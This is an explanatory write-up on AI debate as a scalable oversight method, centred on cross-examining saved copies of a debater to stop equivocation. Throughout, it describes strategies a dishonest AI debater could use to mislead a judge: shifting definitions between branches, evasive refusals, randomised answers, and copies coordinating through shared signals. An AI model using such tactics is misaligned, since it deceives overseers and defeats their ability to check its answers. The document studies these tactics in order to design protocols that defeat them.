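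*Socrates or Smartypants* (2025) tested whether nine models could name the fallacy in a single sentence. The models identified equivocation in 51% to 89% of cases, averaging 67%. They also reported fallacies in many sound sentences. One model objected that the advice for beginners to start on a flat board was too general. Producing equivocations was easier, and a model asked directly for examples did so well that the researchers saw little need for their more elaborate method of generating them. Those examples included simple puns, such as confusing a pound of weight with a pound of money, so they are weak evidence of how well models could hide a shift in a long argument.

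Contracts are a closer test of the problem in debate, because they define terms in one place and use them in another. In *Better Call CLAUSE*, Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) altered contracts in several ways, including by using defined terms inconsistently. When they tested this change on one collection of contracts, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 91.4% of the altered documents, but it also flagged nearly all the unaltered ones. Its overall accuracy was 47.7%, and the other three models they tested scored at most 50.4%. All four were fairly small or older models.

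Small changes to a definition can be especially hard to see. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) describes a test of whether models could spot falsified definitions. Every model missed the same 69, and 62 of these had structural changes, such as a missing qualifier. For example, the original definition of "conversational" concerned interaction between a user and a system. The false version left out who was interacting, so it could also cover two systems talking to each other. A debater could widen a term between rounds with the same kind of omission.

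Good scores on fallacy tests may also exaggerate what a model can do. *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (Singh, Pathak and Singh, 2026) argues that detectors learn to recognise a type of argument but not whether it has been used correctly. For example, citing a talk-show host on the climate is a fallacious appeal to authority, but citing a climatologist is reasonable. The researchers wrote sound arguments with the same patterns as common fallacies. A trained detector wrongly flagged 58.9% of them, compared with 16.6% of the sound arguments in the original test. Three general-purpose language models showed the same tendency.

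Singh and colleagues did not include equivocation among their eight fallacies. But a judge model with a similar weakness might treat any ambiguous word as a sign of equivocation and rule against an honest debater who had used the word harmlessly.

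## How does cross-examination hold a debater to one meaning?

In cross-examination, a debater can ask what its opponent meant by a claim. The question goes to a copy of the opponent saved just after the opponent made the claim. The copy has no access to later rounds, so it cannot pick whichever meaning suits the branch the debate has since followed.

Barnes told Filan that she first tried a simpler method, in which debaters wrote down in advance every claim they might need and could then use only those claims. This was unworkable because a debate can go in too many directions, and an opponent can look for a question the list does not cover. Christiano mentioned the problem to Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory. Voss suggested putting the question to a version of the debater that lacked knowledge of what came later in the debate.

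### The rules of questioning

Barnes and colleagues set out the procedure in their 2020 rules:

1. A debater picks an earlier claim, objection or cross-examination answer and writes a question about it of at most 200 characters.
2. The question goes to a copy of whoever wrote that text, in the state they were in just after writing it.
3. The copy answers in at most 200 characters.
4. The questioner can put the same question to several copies, perhaps ten, and choose which answer to show the judge. The copies cannot communicate with one another.
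5. If the questioner uses the exchange, it takes the place of an argument in the transcript, which also records who answered.

Cross-examination takes place outside the main debate. The judge reads none of it unless a debater quotes an exchange, and then reads at most 400 characters.

Saving a copy of a language model is easy. Its weights, the numbers set in training, stay the same during the debate, and its answers depend on the text it receives. Giving it only the text up to a certain claim therefore recreates the debater as it was at that point. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), a theoretical paper, notes two ways to do this: running several copies of a model, or querying a single one with earlier messages removed.

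Descriptions of cross-examination differ in how much of the debate the opponent's copy remembers. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), a debater questions a copy of the opponent from two moves earlier, which fits the 2020 rules. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) instead describes erasing the opponent's memory of the debate and asking whether a proposition is true or false. That would work for a question such as "are there more than 5 million weekly users?", but a copy that doesn't remember making a claim cannot explain what it meant by "active user" in that claim. Cross-examination can therefore catch equivocation only if the copy remembers the claim and nothing after it.

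Barnes explained to Filan that, with cross-examination, a statement means whatever its writer would have said it meant if asked right after writing it. Debaters therefore only have to define what an opponent asks about, not everything at the start. If an answer contains another unclear term, the questioner can ask the copy of the debater that gave the answer what it means.

### Why both consistent and inconsistent answers help

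When the dishonest debater argues that X is true and that X implies Y, the honest debater can ask a copy of its opponent which reading of X it meant. The copy does not know which part of the argument the honest debater is attacking, so it cannot tell which answer would protect the argument.

If the copies all give the same answer, the honest debater attacks the part of the argument that fails on that reading. The honest debater can always win in this order, with the dishonest debater choosing a reading before seeing the challenge. If the copies give different answers, the honest debater can show the judge that the opponent hasn't settled on one meaning.

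In the active-users example, the honest debater could ask whether someone who logged in only once this year is an active user. If the copy answers yes, the honest debater attacks the claim that an active user spends $5 a month, because the average across everyone who logged in is $1. If it answers no, the honest debater attacks the count of 10 million active users, because only 2 million people use the service every week. Either way, the judge rules on a false leaf claim with the definition quoted beside it.

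The wording of the question can also reveal which figure the honest debater plans to attack. A copy asked "who are the active users who spend $5 a month?" may guess that the target is the spending figure and answer "weekly users". Asking whether someone who logged in once counts as an active user reveals less, because the honest debater would need to know this whichever figure they meant to attack.

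Barnes and colleagues tell the judge to assume that at least one debater is perfectly honest. So if the judge catches a debater lying or misleading, that debater should lose, and the judge does not have to work out which of two conflicting answers is correct. Comparing two short answers about the same word is also much easier than following an objection that spans two branches of the argument.

The assumption may be false, since both debaters could be lying. Barnes and colleagues reply that honesty is still the best strategy if an honest debater beats every dishonest strategy more than half the time. They are less sure how the assumption would affect training, because a judge who rewards only complete honesty gives a model little reason to become slightly more honest.

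The judge can also treat a claim as true if both debaters accept it, so debaters can use cross-examination early on to establish claims they agree on. Cross-examination settles what their words mean, but Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that debaters can still choose which true claims to present and how to frame them.

### The prime number debate

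Barnes and colleagues illustrate cross-examination with the prime number debate. The dishonest debater has claimed that there are 5 primes up to 10, although there are only four: 2, 3, 5 and 7. Suppose the claim rests on these two sub-claims:

- There are 3 primes between 0 and 5.
- There are 2 primes between 5 and 10.

The dishonest debater can defend the first by listing 2, 3 and 5, and the second by listing 5 and 7, which counts 5 twice.

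Before objecting to anything, the honest debater asks what "between 5 and 10" means, using the signs <, > and =. Asking for signs makes it harder to reply with another vague phrase, such as "from 5 to 10". If "between" has the same meaning in both sub-claims, there are four possible answers:

| Which ends of the range count? | 3 primes between 0 and 5? | 2 primes between 5 and 10? | Does adding the two counts give the number of primes up to 10? |
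|---|---|---|---|
| Both | True (2, 3, 5) | True (5, 7) | No, it counts 5 twice |
| Only the upper end | True (2, 3, 5) | False (7) | Yes |
| Only the lower end | False (2, 3) | True (5, 7) | Yes, since 10 is not prime |
| Neither | False (2, 3) | False (7) | No, it leaves out 5 |

Every row contains a flaw, and the honest debater can use the answer to find it. If both ends count, the two sub-claims are true, so the honest debater has to object to adding them. If only the lower end counts, the first sub-claim is false. If neither end counts, the honest debater can attack either sub-claim.

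In the example, the dishonest debater answers that "between 5 and 10" means greater than 5 and no greater than 10. The two ranges now fit together without overlapping, so the addition is sound, but the second sub-claim is false. The honest debater objects that this range contains only one prime, and the debate moves to that sub-claim. If the dishonest debater then tries to count 5, the honest debater can quote the earlier answer. The judge only has to check the numbers from 6 to 10.

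The dishonest debater might also claim that "between" has different meanings in the two sub-claims. The honest debater would then need to ask about each sub-claim, but could still show that the total is false. If 5 counts in both ranges, the addition is wrong. If it counts in only one or in neither, at least one sub-claim is false.

The honest debater has to ask which meaning is intended before objecting, or be able to predict the answer. Suppose it objects to the second sub-claim and only then learns from a copy that both ends count. The copy has answered consistently, but the debate is now about a true sub-claim, and the flaw is in the addition one level up. Barnes expects the honest debater to be able to predict the answer because the two debaters are copies of the same model and share its internal computations. A reader of the writeup suggests that a debater who discovers the ambiguity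 late could abandon the current line of questioning and start again on the other part of the argument, though this would make the debate longer.

### The iceberg question

In the iceberg debate, the dishonest debater argued that the tub would overflow because the iceberg sinks lower as its air escapes, increasing its displacement. Barnes and colleagues suggest asking the copy whether "the iceberg's displacement" refers to the ice and air below the waterline or only to the ice. If the usual answer is only the ice, the honest debater accepts that this volume increases but objects that the total displacement doesn't have to, so the tub doesn't have to overflow. If the usual answer includes the air, the honest debater disputes the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, because the air escapes instead of sinking. Barnes and colleagues expect the honest debater to win reliably in both cases. The copy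 might also refuse to answer or reject both options, which is harder to deal with.

### Asking the same question ten times

A dishonest debater might try to avoid committing to one reading by answering at random. Suppose there are two readings and each copy of the debater independently gives the first with probability p. The probability that ten answers include both readings is 1 − p<sup>10</sup> − (1 − p)<sup>10</sup>.

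| How often copies give each reading | Chance that ten answers include both | Chance that they include the more common one |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| 70% and 30% | 97.2% | Over 99.9% |
| 90% and 10% | 65.1% | Over 99.9% |
| 99% and 1% | 9.6% | Over 99.9% |

If each of the ten copies is equally likely to give either answer, the honest debater will almost certainly have a contradiction to show the judge. If each copy has a 90% chance of giving one answer and a 10% chance of giving the other, there is a 35% chance that all ten agree, but then the honest debater hardly needs a contradiction because the majority answer already shows where to attack.

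The last column of the table matters more than the middle one. One of the two readings must have a probability of at least one half, so the chance that it is missing from all ten answers is at most 1 in 1,024. The honest debater can therefore attack whichever part fails on that reading, and will almost certainly have a quotation that commits the opponent to that reading. If the opponent defends that part by switching to the rarer reading, the honest debater can use the quotation to show the switch.

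Letting the questioner choose the most useful of ten answers could also hurt an honest debater. Suppose an honest debater words one answer in a hundred so carelessly that it seems to contradict the rest. An opponent who asks one question ten times has a 9.6% chance of getting at least one such answer, and an opponent who asks ten questions ten times each has a 63% chance. The judge sees the answer the questioner selected and may not know that the other 99 were fine. Reporting how many copies agreed would help the judge tell a slip from a change of meaning.

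The dishonest debater would do best if all its copies gave the same answer and the opponent could not predict it, but this is difficult when the opponent is also a copy. Barnes and colleagues compare the problem to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, in which all four players are copies of one another. Teammates lose if they play different moves, but they have no secret way to agree on one. If a player can work out what their teammate will choose, so can the other team, which then plays the move that beats it. If players choose at random, teammates often fail to match. Barnes and colleagues think this game has no equilibrium, meaning no set of strategies that every player would be content to keep. They worry that training models on it could produce strange or unstable behaviour.

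### Refusing to answer

A debater can also try to evade cross-examination by saying nothing definite. When asked whether some claim C is true, the copy might reply that the question is badly framed and that C is neither true nor false. This reply neither contradicts anything nor shows the honest debater where to attack.

Barnes and colleagues suggest rephrasing the question to address the copy's complaint. If the copy still won't answer, the honest debater can quote the exchange to show the judge that the opponent is being evasive. The researchers also argue that evasion hurts the dishonest debater, who needs specific claims to support a conclusion. A debater who would not say whether C is true should not be able to rely on C later. If they try, the honest debater can quote the refusal.

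In the active-users example, the copy might say that "active" is a matter of degree and decline to say whether one login a year is enough. The dishonest debater then has trouble defending the 10 million figure, which includes people who logged in once. They could still defend the spending figure, unless the honest debater points out that the total also depends on the user count.

Barnes and colleagues say they are hopeful, but they call their general argument "hand-wavy." They think some dishonest strategy might still defeat cross-examination, probably by combining evasion with inconsistency. Their worked examples involve ambiguities that a single question can resolve. They hope the same approach will work when a concept is too complicated to pin down in the space available, but they have not shown this for ordinary language. They report that in complexity theory, cross-examination extends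 the range of problems debate can handle.

An honest debater sometimes ought to reject a question. A reader of the writeup gives the example "Are viruses alive?", which even people who understand all the biology may be unable to answer because "alive" is too vague. A dishonest debater could win by asking badly framed questions if the judge penalised every refusal, or avoid committing to anything if the judge accepted them all. The judge would therefore have to decide whether the argument depends on the point the debater refused to settle, which may be hard for a judge who doesn't understand the subject.

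### Substitutes for human debaters

Barnes and colleagues tested their rules on people, who cannot be copied. They designed two substitutes meant to give debaters the same incentives.

In the first, backtracking, a human debater answers questions about their own earlier claims. If an answer surprises the opponent, the debate returns to the round where the claim appeared. The debater confirms the answer, and both sides replay the debate from there. An opponent who attacked the wrong sub-claim can then attack the right one.

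If a debate ends without backtracking, both debaters were able to predict every answer they wanted to use. This has the same effect as making them commit to those answers at the start. However, a debater who expects to lose could keep claiming to be surprised, and the debate would never end. Backtracking therefore relies on good faith, and the debaters also have to tell each other in advance how they would answer. Barnes and colleagues accept this in an experiment with people because they aim to imitate a rule that would not need good faith when applied to AI systems.

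The second substitute uses teams of two. One member of each team debates while the other waits outside the room. The debaters write notes about what they mean, which the judge does not see. If team A suspects that team B's debater has changed the meaning of a claim, it can issue a challenge:

1. Team B's absent member reads the debate and the notes up to the disputed claim, then answers the question about it.
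2. Team A's absent member reads the whole debate and both answers, without knowing who gave which.
3. If they correctly identify the answer from team B's absent member, team A wins the debate.

If team B's debater has adjusted the meaning to suit later events, the two answers should differ in a predictable way, which gives team A an advantage. Barnes and colleagues had not tested the idea when they published it.

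Readers soon pointed out that a team with a 20% chance of persuading the judge could raise its chance of winning to 50% by making a baseless challenge, because a random guess is right half the time. This is true even if a wrong guess loses the debate. One commenter called this a fatal flaw and argued that a baseless challenge should almost never succeed.

The challenge also gives team A an unfair advantage, because only its absent member gets to read the whole debate. If each debate allowed only one challenge, a dishonest team might use it early so that the honest team could not. Another reader noted that team B's absent member could try to predict how the debate would develop and give the answer that their teammate would later want. The proposal also did not specify what should happen if both answers were the same or differed only in style.

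A commenter proposed replacing the guess with a yes-or-no question, with team A winning if team B's two members gave different answers. But team A could ask something so obscure that two honest teammates might easily disagree, and team B could agree in advance to always answer "yes". Another commenter suggested randomly reversing the question for one of the two teammates, so that the same position would require a "yes" from one and a "no" from the other. This works only if they can't tell which version they got. Yes-or-no questions also reveal less than open ones, since two people can both say "yes" while meaning different things.

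In a later version, Barnes and Christiano replaced the guessing with a teammate who has seen the debate only up to the disputed statement and answers the questions directly. Nobody can win by a lucky guess, and debaters have a reason to leave their teammates clear notes. But a teammate is a different person with their own understanding of the subject, so if an honest debater's notes are incomplete, the teammate's answer may look like a change of meaning. A copy of the debater would have remembered what they meant.

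### Cross-examination in competitive debate

Touro's *Cross-Examination*, a chapter on competitive Lincoln-Douglas debate, explains that each debater faces three minutes of questions after their first speech. Some of these questions are meant to remove ambiguity. For example, a debater might ask whether the opponent claims that capital punishment deters all crime or only murder.

Answers can commit a speaker to a position here too. In one debate the chapter describes, a speaker defended a standard of "Kantian justice" and agreed under questioning that he had chosen it because it makes people more satisfied. In the next speech, his opponent argued that satisfying people is a utilitarian aim, so the speaker had accepted a different standard. The speaker spent the rest of the debate trying to defend his case on utilitarian grounds, which he had not planned.

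As in AI debate, an answer helps only if the questioner uses it, because the judge ignores anything said in cross-examination that the questioner's side does not bring up in its next speech. The timing also gives some of the same protection as a saved copy, because questions come before the opponent's reply, when the speaker may not yet know which part of the case the opponent will attack.

However, the person answering remembers everything said so far and can use it to guess where the questioner is heading. The questioner also cannot ask ten independent versions of the speaker and compare their answers. If a term changes meaning in a later speech, nobody can go back and question the speaker as they were before the change. Touro advises a questioner whose opponent keeps dodging to move on, because the three minutes pass quickly.

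*Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, recommends American policy debate as a model for AI systems. In this format, two teams of two speak in turn, and a three-minute cross-examination follows each of the first four speeches. The post describes cross-examination as especially useful for exposing errors, deception and bad citations. Two former competitive debaters replied that human formats are more useful as examples of how debate can fail than as models to copy.

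One of them, who now works on AI debate, pointed out that human debaters have to present their whole argument in their opening speeches. If they use a term in two senses, both uses are usually on record, and an opponent can ask about them. In AI debate, the second use may be in a branch that nobody has written out, so the opponent has to ask a saved copy of the debater.

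## What has been proved about cross-examination, and what does the proof assume?

The main result, from complexity theory, is that cross-examination lets a judge settle harder problems than ordinary debate can, provided both debaters play perfectly. Complexity theory sorts problems by how the time or memory a computer needs to solve them grows with the size of the input.

The theorems replace the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length n, such as n². A program that takes exponential time, such as 2<sup>n</sup> steps, soon becomes impractical as n grows. For an input of length 100, n² is 10,000 and 2<sup>n</sup> is about 10<sup>30</sup>.

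### PSPACE and NEXP

PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. In *A Game-Theoretic Classification of Interactive Complexity Classes*, Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor (1995) recall an earlier result that describes PSPACE through games in which two players both see every move and the number of moves is polynomial in the size of the starting position. Deciding who can force a win may require trying exponentially many sequences of moves, but the computer can erase each sequence before trying the next.

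NEXP is the class of problems where every "yes" answer has a proof, which may be exponentially long, that a computer could check in exponential time. For example, a short rule can determine which points are linked in a network of 2<sup>100</sup> points. The problem is to decide whether every point can be coloured red, green or blue so that no two linked points match. A full list of colours would prove that the answer is yes, but nobody could write it down or read it. NEXP contains every problem in PSPACE, and complexity theorists expect it to be larger.

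### Why ordinary debate stops at PSPACE

Irving and colleagues showed that debate with perfect play can solve any problem in PSPACE. For each such problem, there is a polynomial-time judge before whom the debater with the right answer can always win.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* describes how a short debate can check a very long computation by repeatedly halving it. Debater A claims that a machine will be in a certain state after T steps, where a state is a complete record of the machine's memory at one moment.

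1. A gives the state halfway through.
2. B says which half of the computation contains an error.
3. The debaters repeat this on the half that B chose.
4. After about log<sub>2</sub> T rounds, a single step remains, and the judge checks it.

If A's final state is wrong, at least one half must contain an error, so B always has a faulty half to choose. A computation of 2<sup>100</sup> steps takes only 100 rounds. But the judge has to read a whole state in every round, so the method works only if states are short.

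No method, however clever, lets ordinary debate solve problems outside PSPACE. Barnes and colleagues explain that a computer with enough memory for one transcript can search through all possible debates, backtracking after each one, and work out who would win. Because a polynomial-time judge can read only a polynomial amount of text, this search needs only polynomial memory, so any problem that ordinary debate can solve is already in PSPACE.

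### A state too long to write out

Barnes and colleagues explain ambiguity using a machine that exceeds this limit. It runs for 2<sup>n</sup> steps, and its state is longer than the debate transcript, so debaters can only describe its states, and a description can be read in many ways.

A toy machine shows how a dishonest debater could use this. The machine starts at 1 and adds 1 at every step, so after eight steps it reaches 9. The debater claims that it reaches 10. The state after four steps would have to be 5 to follow from the start, but 6 to lead to 10. A debater who describes that state only as "5 or 6" can choose 5 if the opponent challenges the first half and 6 if the opponent challenges the second.

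In the first round, one question is enough to stop this, even for the large machine. Only one middle state follows from the start, and Barnes and colleagues assume that only one leads to the false ending. The two differ in at least one bit (a single 0 or 1), so the honest debater asks for that bit. If the answer matches the state that follows from the start, the second half must be wrong. If it matches the state that leads to the false ending, the first half must be wrong. (The writeup gives these the other way round, apparently by mistake.)

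Two moves later, the debaters are arguing about a stretch in the middle of the computation and have described only the states at its beginning and end. Suppose a state has a million bits and the debater's descriptions and answers fix 1,000 of them. Then 2<sup>999,000</sup> states are still possible. Exponentially many readings of the middle state may follow from some reading of the beginning, and exponentially many may lead to some reading of the end, even if no reading does both. This is the X1/X2 trick, with the two halves of the computation in place of "X is true" and "X implies Y". The honest debater can't find the faulty half with any polynomial number of questions.

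### How isolated copies turn answers into a table

Cross-examination lets the honest debater put these questions to copies saved at the start of the debate. A copy that receives only the question "what is bit 412 of the state at step 7,000?" has no information about which half is in dispute, so it can't adjust its answer to protect that half.

Suppose that for every bit of every state, more than half of the copies would give the same answer. Together, these majority answers form a table with one complete state for each step, although nobody ever writes it out. The honest debater can then play as if the opponent had published the table. For the toy machine, it might look like this:

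| Steps taken | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct state | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| State according to the copies | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |

The dishonest debater can put the error anywhere, but a list that starts at 1 and ends at 10 after eight steps must contain a step that does not add exactly 1. Here that step goes from 5 to 7. The honest debater challenges the second half, then the stretch from step 4 to step 6, and finally the faulty step.

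The same method works for the large machine. A single step of computation involves only a few bits, so the judge can check it without reading a whole state. In the last round, the dishonest debater might give different bits to make the step look correct. But then at least one bit contradicts the table, and by asking several fresh copies about it, the honest debater will almost certainly get an answer that exposes the change. The writeup works through only the case where most copies agree on each bit. If they split evenly, the honest debater can quote their conflicting answers.

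Instead of recording a computation, the table can list the colour of every point in the colouring problem. If four points are each linked to the other three, three colours are not enough, but a debater who hears which pair the judge will inspect can pass any of the six possible checks by naming two different colours. If each copy hears about only one point, the four answers are fixed, and at least two of them must match. The opponent names that pair, and the judge compares only those two colours, as it would even in a network of 2<sup>100</sup> points.

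This is how cross-examination raises debate from PSPACE to NEXP. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, a 2020 post that ranks several training methods by complexity class, notes that such proofs give a minimum, so a method may do more than its listed class suggests.

### Comparison with questioning two suspects separately

Complexity theorists already knew that separate questioning gives a judge more power. In 1991 they proved that a polynomial-time judge can settle any problem in NEXP by questioning two all-powerful provers who cannot talk to each other, a result known as MIP = NEXP (MIP stands for "multi-prover interactive proofs"). Like suspects in separate rooms, the provers can agree on a story beforehand but can't adjust it to each other's answers.

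In the classical setting, both provers may work together to fool the judge, who must find the flaw by asking random questions. With the four linked points, a random pair exposes a bad colouring at least one time in six. But a network of 2<sup>100</sup> points might have only one bad link, and the judge would almost never find it. The classical proof solves this by rewriting the problem in terms of polynomials, so that a single error shows up in many places. In debate, the judge doesn't have to search at random, because the opponent points to the bad link.

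This difference matters when the judge is a person, because a debater can ask for a person's opinion but can't rewrite that person as a set of polynomials. According to *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, the main theorems about non-competing provers are false when the problem depends on such a black box, but competition between the provers makes efficient checking possible again. Unlike the classical result, debate then needs a capable opponent with a reason to expose the flaw.

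The same jump in difficulty appears in games. A table in *Constraint Logic* puts two-player games with a limited number of moves in PSPACE, and such games between teams with hidden information in NEXPTIME, another name for NEXP. *Algorithmic Lower Bounds* (Demaine and Heroor, 2014) also places these team games in NEXPTIME. A debater and its isolated copies are in effect a team whose members see different parts of the game.

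### When human judgments vary

People may answer the same question differently, so *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* also covers judgments that involve chance. In its example, a model reviewing research on caffeine and learning has to decide whether a study has a clear flaw. The model estimates that a person would say yes with probability 3/4. If the opponent disputes this estimate, human raters look at that one study, and the model wins if close to three quarters of them say yes.

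If nobody objects, the debaters have to draw the next result at random with the stated probability. Each debater asks an isolated copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1, and they add the two numbers and keep only the fractional part. Neither side can bias the total because neither copy knows the other's number.

Under this protocol, the honest debater wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate and taking the majority result raises that probability. The theorem assumes that small changes in the raters' judgments have only a limited effect on the final answer. The number of human judgments grows with K², where K measures how much such changes can be magnified. The researchers also checked a version of the proof by computer, though that version takes its random numbers from outside the debate instead of from copies.

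### Three assumptions behind the NEXP result

The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, since they have to find errors in exponentially large tables. A reader of *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* argued that proofs about perfect play therefore don't show that real debaters are safe, because physical machines can't solve problems that need more than polynomial time and so can't play perfectly. Another reader replied that it is still useful to know what would happen with perfect play, just as a proof that a training method would find the best strategy with unlimited resources gives some reason to trust the method.

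Both points seem right. If lying wins under a set of debate rules even with perfect play, that is a good reason to reject them, but passing this test is little evidence that the rules work for debaters with limited abilities. The second reader also pointed out that complexity classes describe how difficulty grows with the size of a problem, not what a person can do today. People can solve small cases of very hard problems, but nobody can multiply a trillion numbers by hand, even though that problem is easy in theory.

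A second assumption is that each debater can predict the other's answers. Barnes and colleagues assume that the honest debater knows what the opponent's copies will say or, if their answers vary, how often they will give each one. This is needed in the colouring problem because the honest debater could ask about all the points if there were four, but with 2<sup>100</sup> it has to know in advance which two linked points will get the same colour.

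A reader of the writeup doubted that being copies of the same model is enough, because two copies racing to solve different puzzles would each concentrate on their own and not know what the other had worked out. Someone replied that the debaters could share their internal computations as well as their weights, with two output layers on one model or a single output layer used twice, but was fairly unsure about such details. *How to Avoid Debate* also questions whether it is realistic to assume that the two models are equally able and that one of them is truthful, and studies proofs with a single prover instead.

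Finally, a debater's copies must have no secret way to coordinate. Preventing them from exchanging messages may not be enough to ensure this. *Computational Game Solving* (2021), a set of lecture notes, describes teammates who prepare several plans and pick one using a shared signal, such as a clock. If each teammate feeds the time into the same random number generator, they all choose the same plan without communicating. Copies of a language model could do this with any detail that appears in all their inputs. Coordinating this way would help the dishonest debater only if the opponent couldn't see the signal or work out how the copies used it.

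### The game may have no equilibrium

Barnes and colleagues think that debate with cross-examination has no equilibrium, like their game of rock-paper-scissors between two teams of copies, in which a team loses if its members choose different moves.

If both members of team A always play rock, team B can play paper and win every time. If team A's members each choose at random, they match only one time in three. Team B can then play rock every time and win seven games in nine, drawing one and losing one.

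No other odds help. Suppose team A's members choose independently, with any probabilities, and team B considers always playing rock, always playing paper and always playing scissors. When team A's moves match, the results of team B's three options cancel out, because one wins, one loses and one draws. When team A's moves differ, all three win. So if team A ever mismatches, at least one option gives team B more wins than losses. If team A never mismatches, its members must always play the same move, since they choose independently, and team B can beat that move. The same is true with the teams reversed. Both teams can't be ahead at once, so at least one of them can always improve by changing its strategy.

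Game theorists study this as "imperfect recall", because a player who answers through isolated copies is like one who forgets each answer before giving the next. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) describes an extreme form, "absentmindedness", in which players can't tell whether they have been in the same situation before, like a copy that answers one of ten identical questions. *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* (2016) confirms that when such players make each random choice separately, a game may have no equilibrium, even if one side's gain is always the other's loss. It is computationally hard to find out whether a particular game has one.

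A secret shared signal would solve the problem in rock-paper-scissors, because each team could pick one move at random and play it together. In debate, such a signal would let a dishonest debater's copies agree on a random table that the opponent couldn't predict. The proof therefore has to rule out shared signals, but without them the game may have no stable outcome.

The rock-paper-scissors example shows why the NEXP result can't guarantee that training will converge. The honest debater's winning move depends on where the dishonest debater's table has its flaw, and the dishonest debater can keep moving the flaw as both of them learn. The example doesn't prove that real training would be unstable.

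Researchers have since looked for protocols with stronger guarantees. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* proves that, under its protocol, being honest and correct is a debater's best strategy whatever the other debater does. It contrasts this with a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy first and the other responds. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) wants complexity theorists to study, among other questions, when methods of supervising stronger AI systems have desirable equilibria.

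### If both debaters are the same model, aren't both inconsistent?

A critic raised this objection in a 2024 online exchange about Google DeepMind's work on debate. In the critic's example, an inventor tries to convince a boss that a box can produce electricity forever, and an opponent argues that this is impossible. Rohin Shah, a researcher at the company, suggested cross-examining the inventor to show that the inventor would agree in other contexts that perpetual motion machines are impossible. The critic replied that the debaters are the same AI in different contexts, so the opponent could be made to contradict itself too.

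Shah accepted that they are the same AI but didn't see this as a problem. A debater following an honest strategy gives the same answer in every context, while a dishonest one calls such machines possible in one context and impossible in another. The critic asked why anyone should assume an honest strategy is available and, if it is, why not skip the debate and ask the honest system. Shah answered that debate theorems don't start with an honest system. They show that under certain rules, honest answers do better than any alternative, so training should favour them.

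This answers the objection about the two debaters being the same, because the argument depends on how a model answers in a given role. A model that knows the box can't work doesn't need to change its answer when it argues against the box. The reply is weaker when the model has no settled view. A model might honestly call a virus alive in one context and not in another, and a dishonest opponent could present this as a contradiction. The reply also doesn't show that training will find the honest strategy. Shah also limited the aim of debate to getting the best answer the AI's knowledge allows, which excludes the case of an inventor who sincerely believes in the box.

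The critic then argued that penalising inconsistency adds a second goal to training, because the model must avoid changing its position on sub-arguments as well as persuade the judge. It isn't clear how to score this, for example whether all sub-arguments should count equally, or what to do when several depend on the same one. Shah's last reply briefly pointed to earlier work on debate and did not address these questions.

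The rules that Barnes and colleagues wrote partly address this problem. A contradiction counts only if it persuades the judge, so the debaters' only goal is still to win. But the judge still has to tell a careless phrase from a change of definition. The formal proof avoids this difficulty because two answers about the same bit either match or differ.

### How much of the transcript must the judge read?

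*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures the judge's work by the number of bits the judge has to look at. A problem's "debate query complexity" is the smallest number of bits that always leads to the right verdict.

They also use the word "cross-examination", but in a different sense. One debater, Alice, writes out an entire computation, and the other, Bob, points to a single error instead of questioning a copy. The computation is a circuit made of gates, each of which combines two bits by a simple rule. For example, an AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob gives the number of a gate whose output is wrong. The judge reads the gate's two inputs and Alice's output for it, then applies the rule to check that output.

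For a circuit with s gates, the judge reads at most log<sub>2</sub> s + 3 bits. With a million gates, that is about 20 bits to find the gate and three to check it.

The researchers compare checking the gate that Bob points to with walking down the circuit one gate at a time, much as recursion follows one path down an argument tree. The judge reads about one bit per level on the walk. In a circuit with a million levels and a trillion gates, the judge might read about a million bits on the walk, but only about 43 bits to check Bob's gate.

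The main theorem covers every problem that an efficient debate can decide. These problems form the class PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE plus a polynomial-length hint that can depend on the input's length but not its content. For inputs of length n, the judge needs to read at most a constant times log n bits. In the proof, Alice writes out the judge's reasoning as a circuit, so the judge only has to check one gate.

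Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that a judge needs to read only around 20 bits of a million-bit input, however complex the problem. This is close to the minimum for any problem whose answer depends on every bit of the input. The upper limit depends on the size of the judge's circuit. If n is the number of input bits, the formula gives about 43 bits for a circuit with n² gates and about 63 for one with n³, both still tiny compared with a million. Letting the judge choose at random which bits to read hardly lowers the number, since a judge who may be wrong up to a third of the time must still read at least log<sub>2</sub> n − 3 bits, or about 17.

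Alice writes down all her answers before Bob chooses his challenge, so she can't change them to suit it. The method therefore protects against shifting answers just as well as saved copies do. But someone has to write out the whole computation, which is impossible for the exponentially large tables behind the NEXP result. Saved copies are useful there because they can answer questions about a table that nobody has written out.

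The theorem also assumes that everyone knows exactly what each gate does. An AND gate has a fixed meaning, but a judge who rules on "there are 10 million active users" has to rely on someone's definition of "active." Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether debates between real language models need as few queries as the theory predicts, and whether the result still holds when the judge is a language model whose inner workings the debaters can't use.

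## Does fixing the definitions expose every false argument?

Fixing the definitions does not expose every false argument. A debater can use every term in one precise sense and still defend a false claim, because the argument may contain an error that neither debater can find. Barnes and Christiano named this the obfuscated arguments problem in December 2020, after they added cross-examination to their rules. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, so they know some step must be wrong, but the argument has too many steps to search. The honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being the wrong one.

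Irving and others had warned years earlier that the best move in a debate might take too much computation to find. Barnes and Christiano added that people debating physics in ordinary language could often create this situation on purpose.

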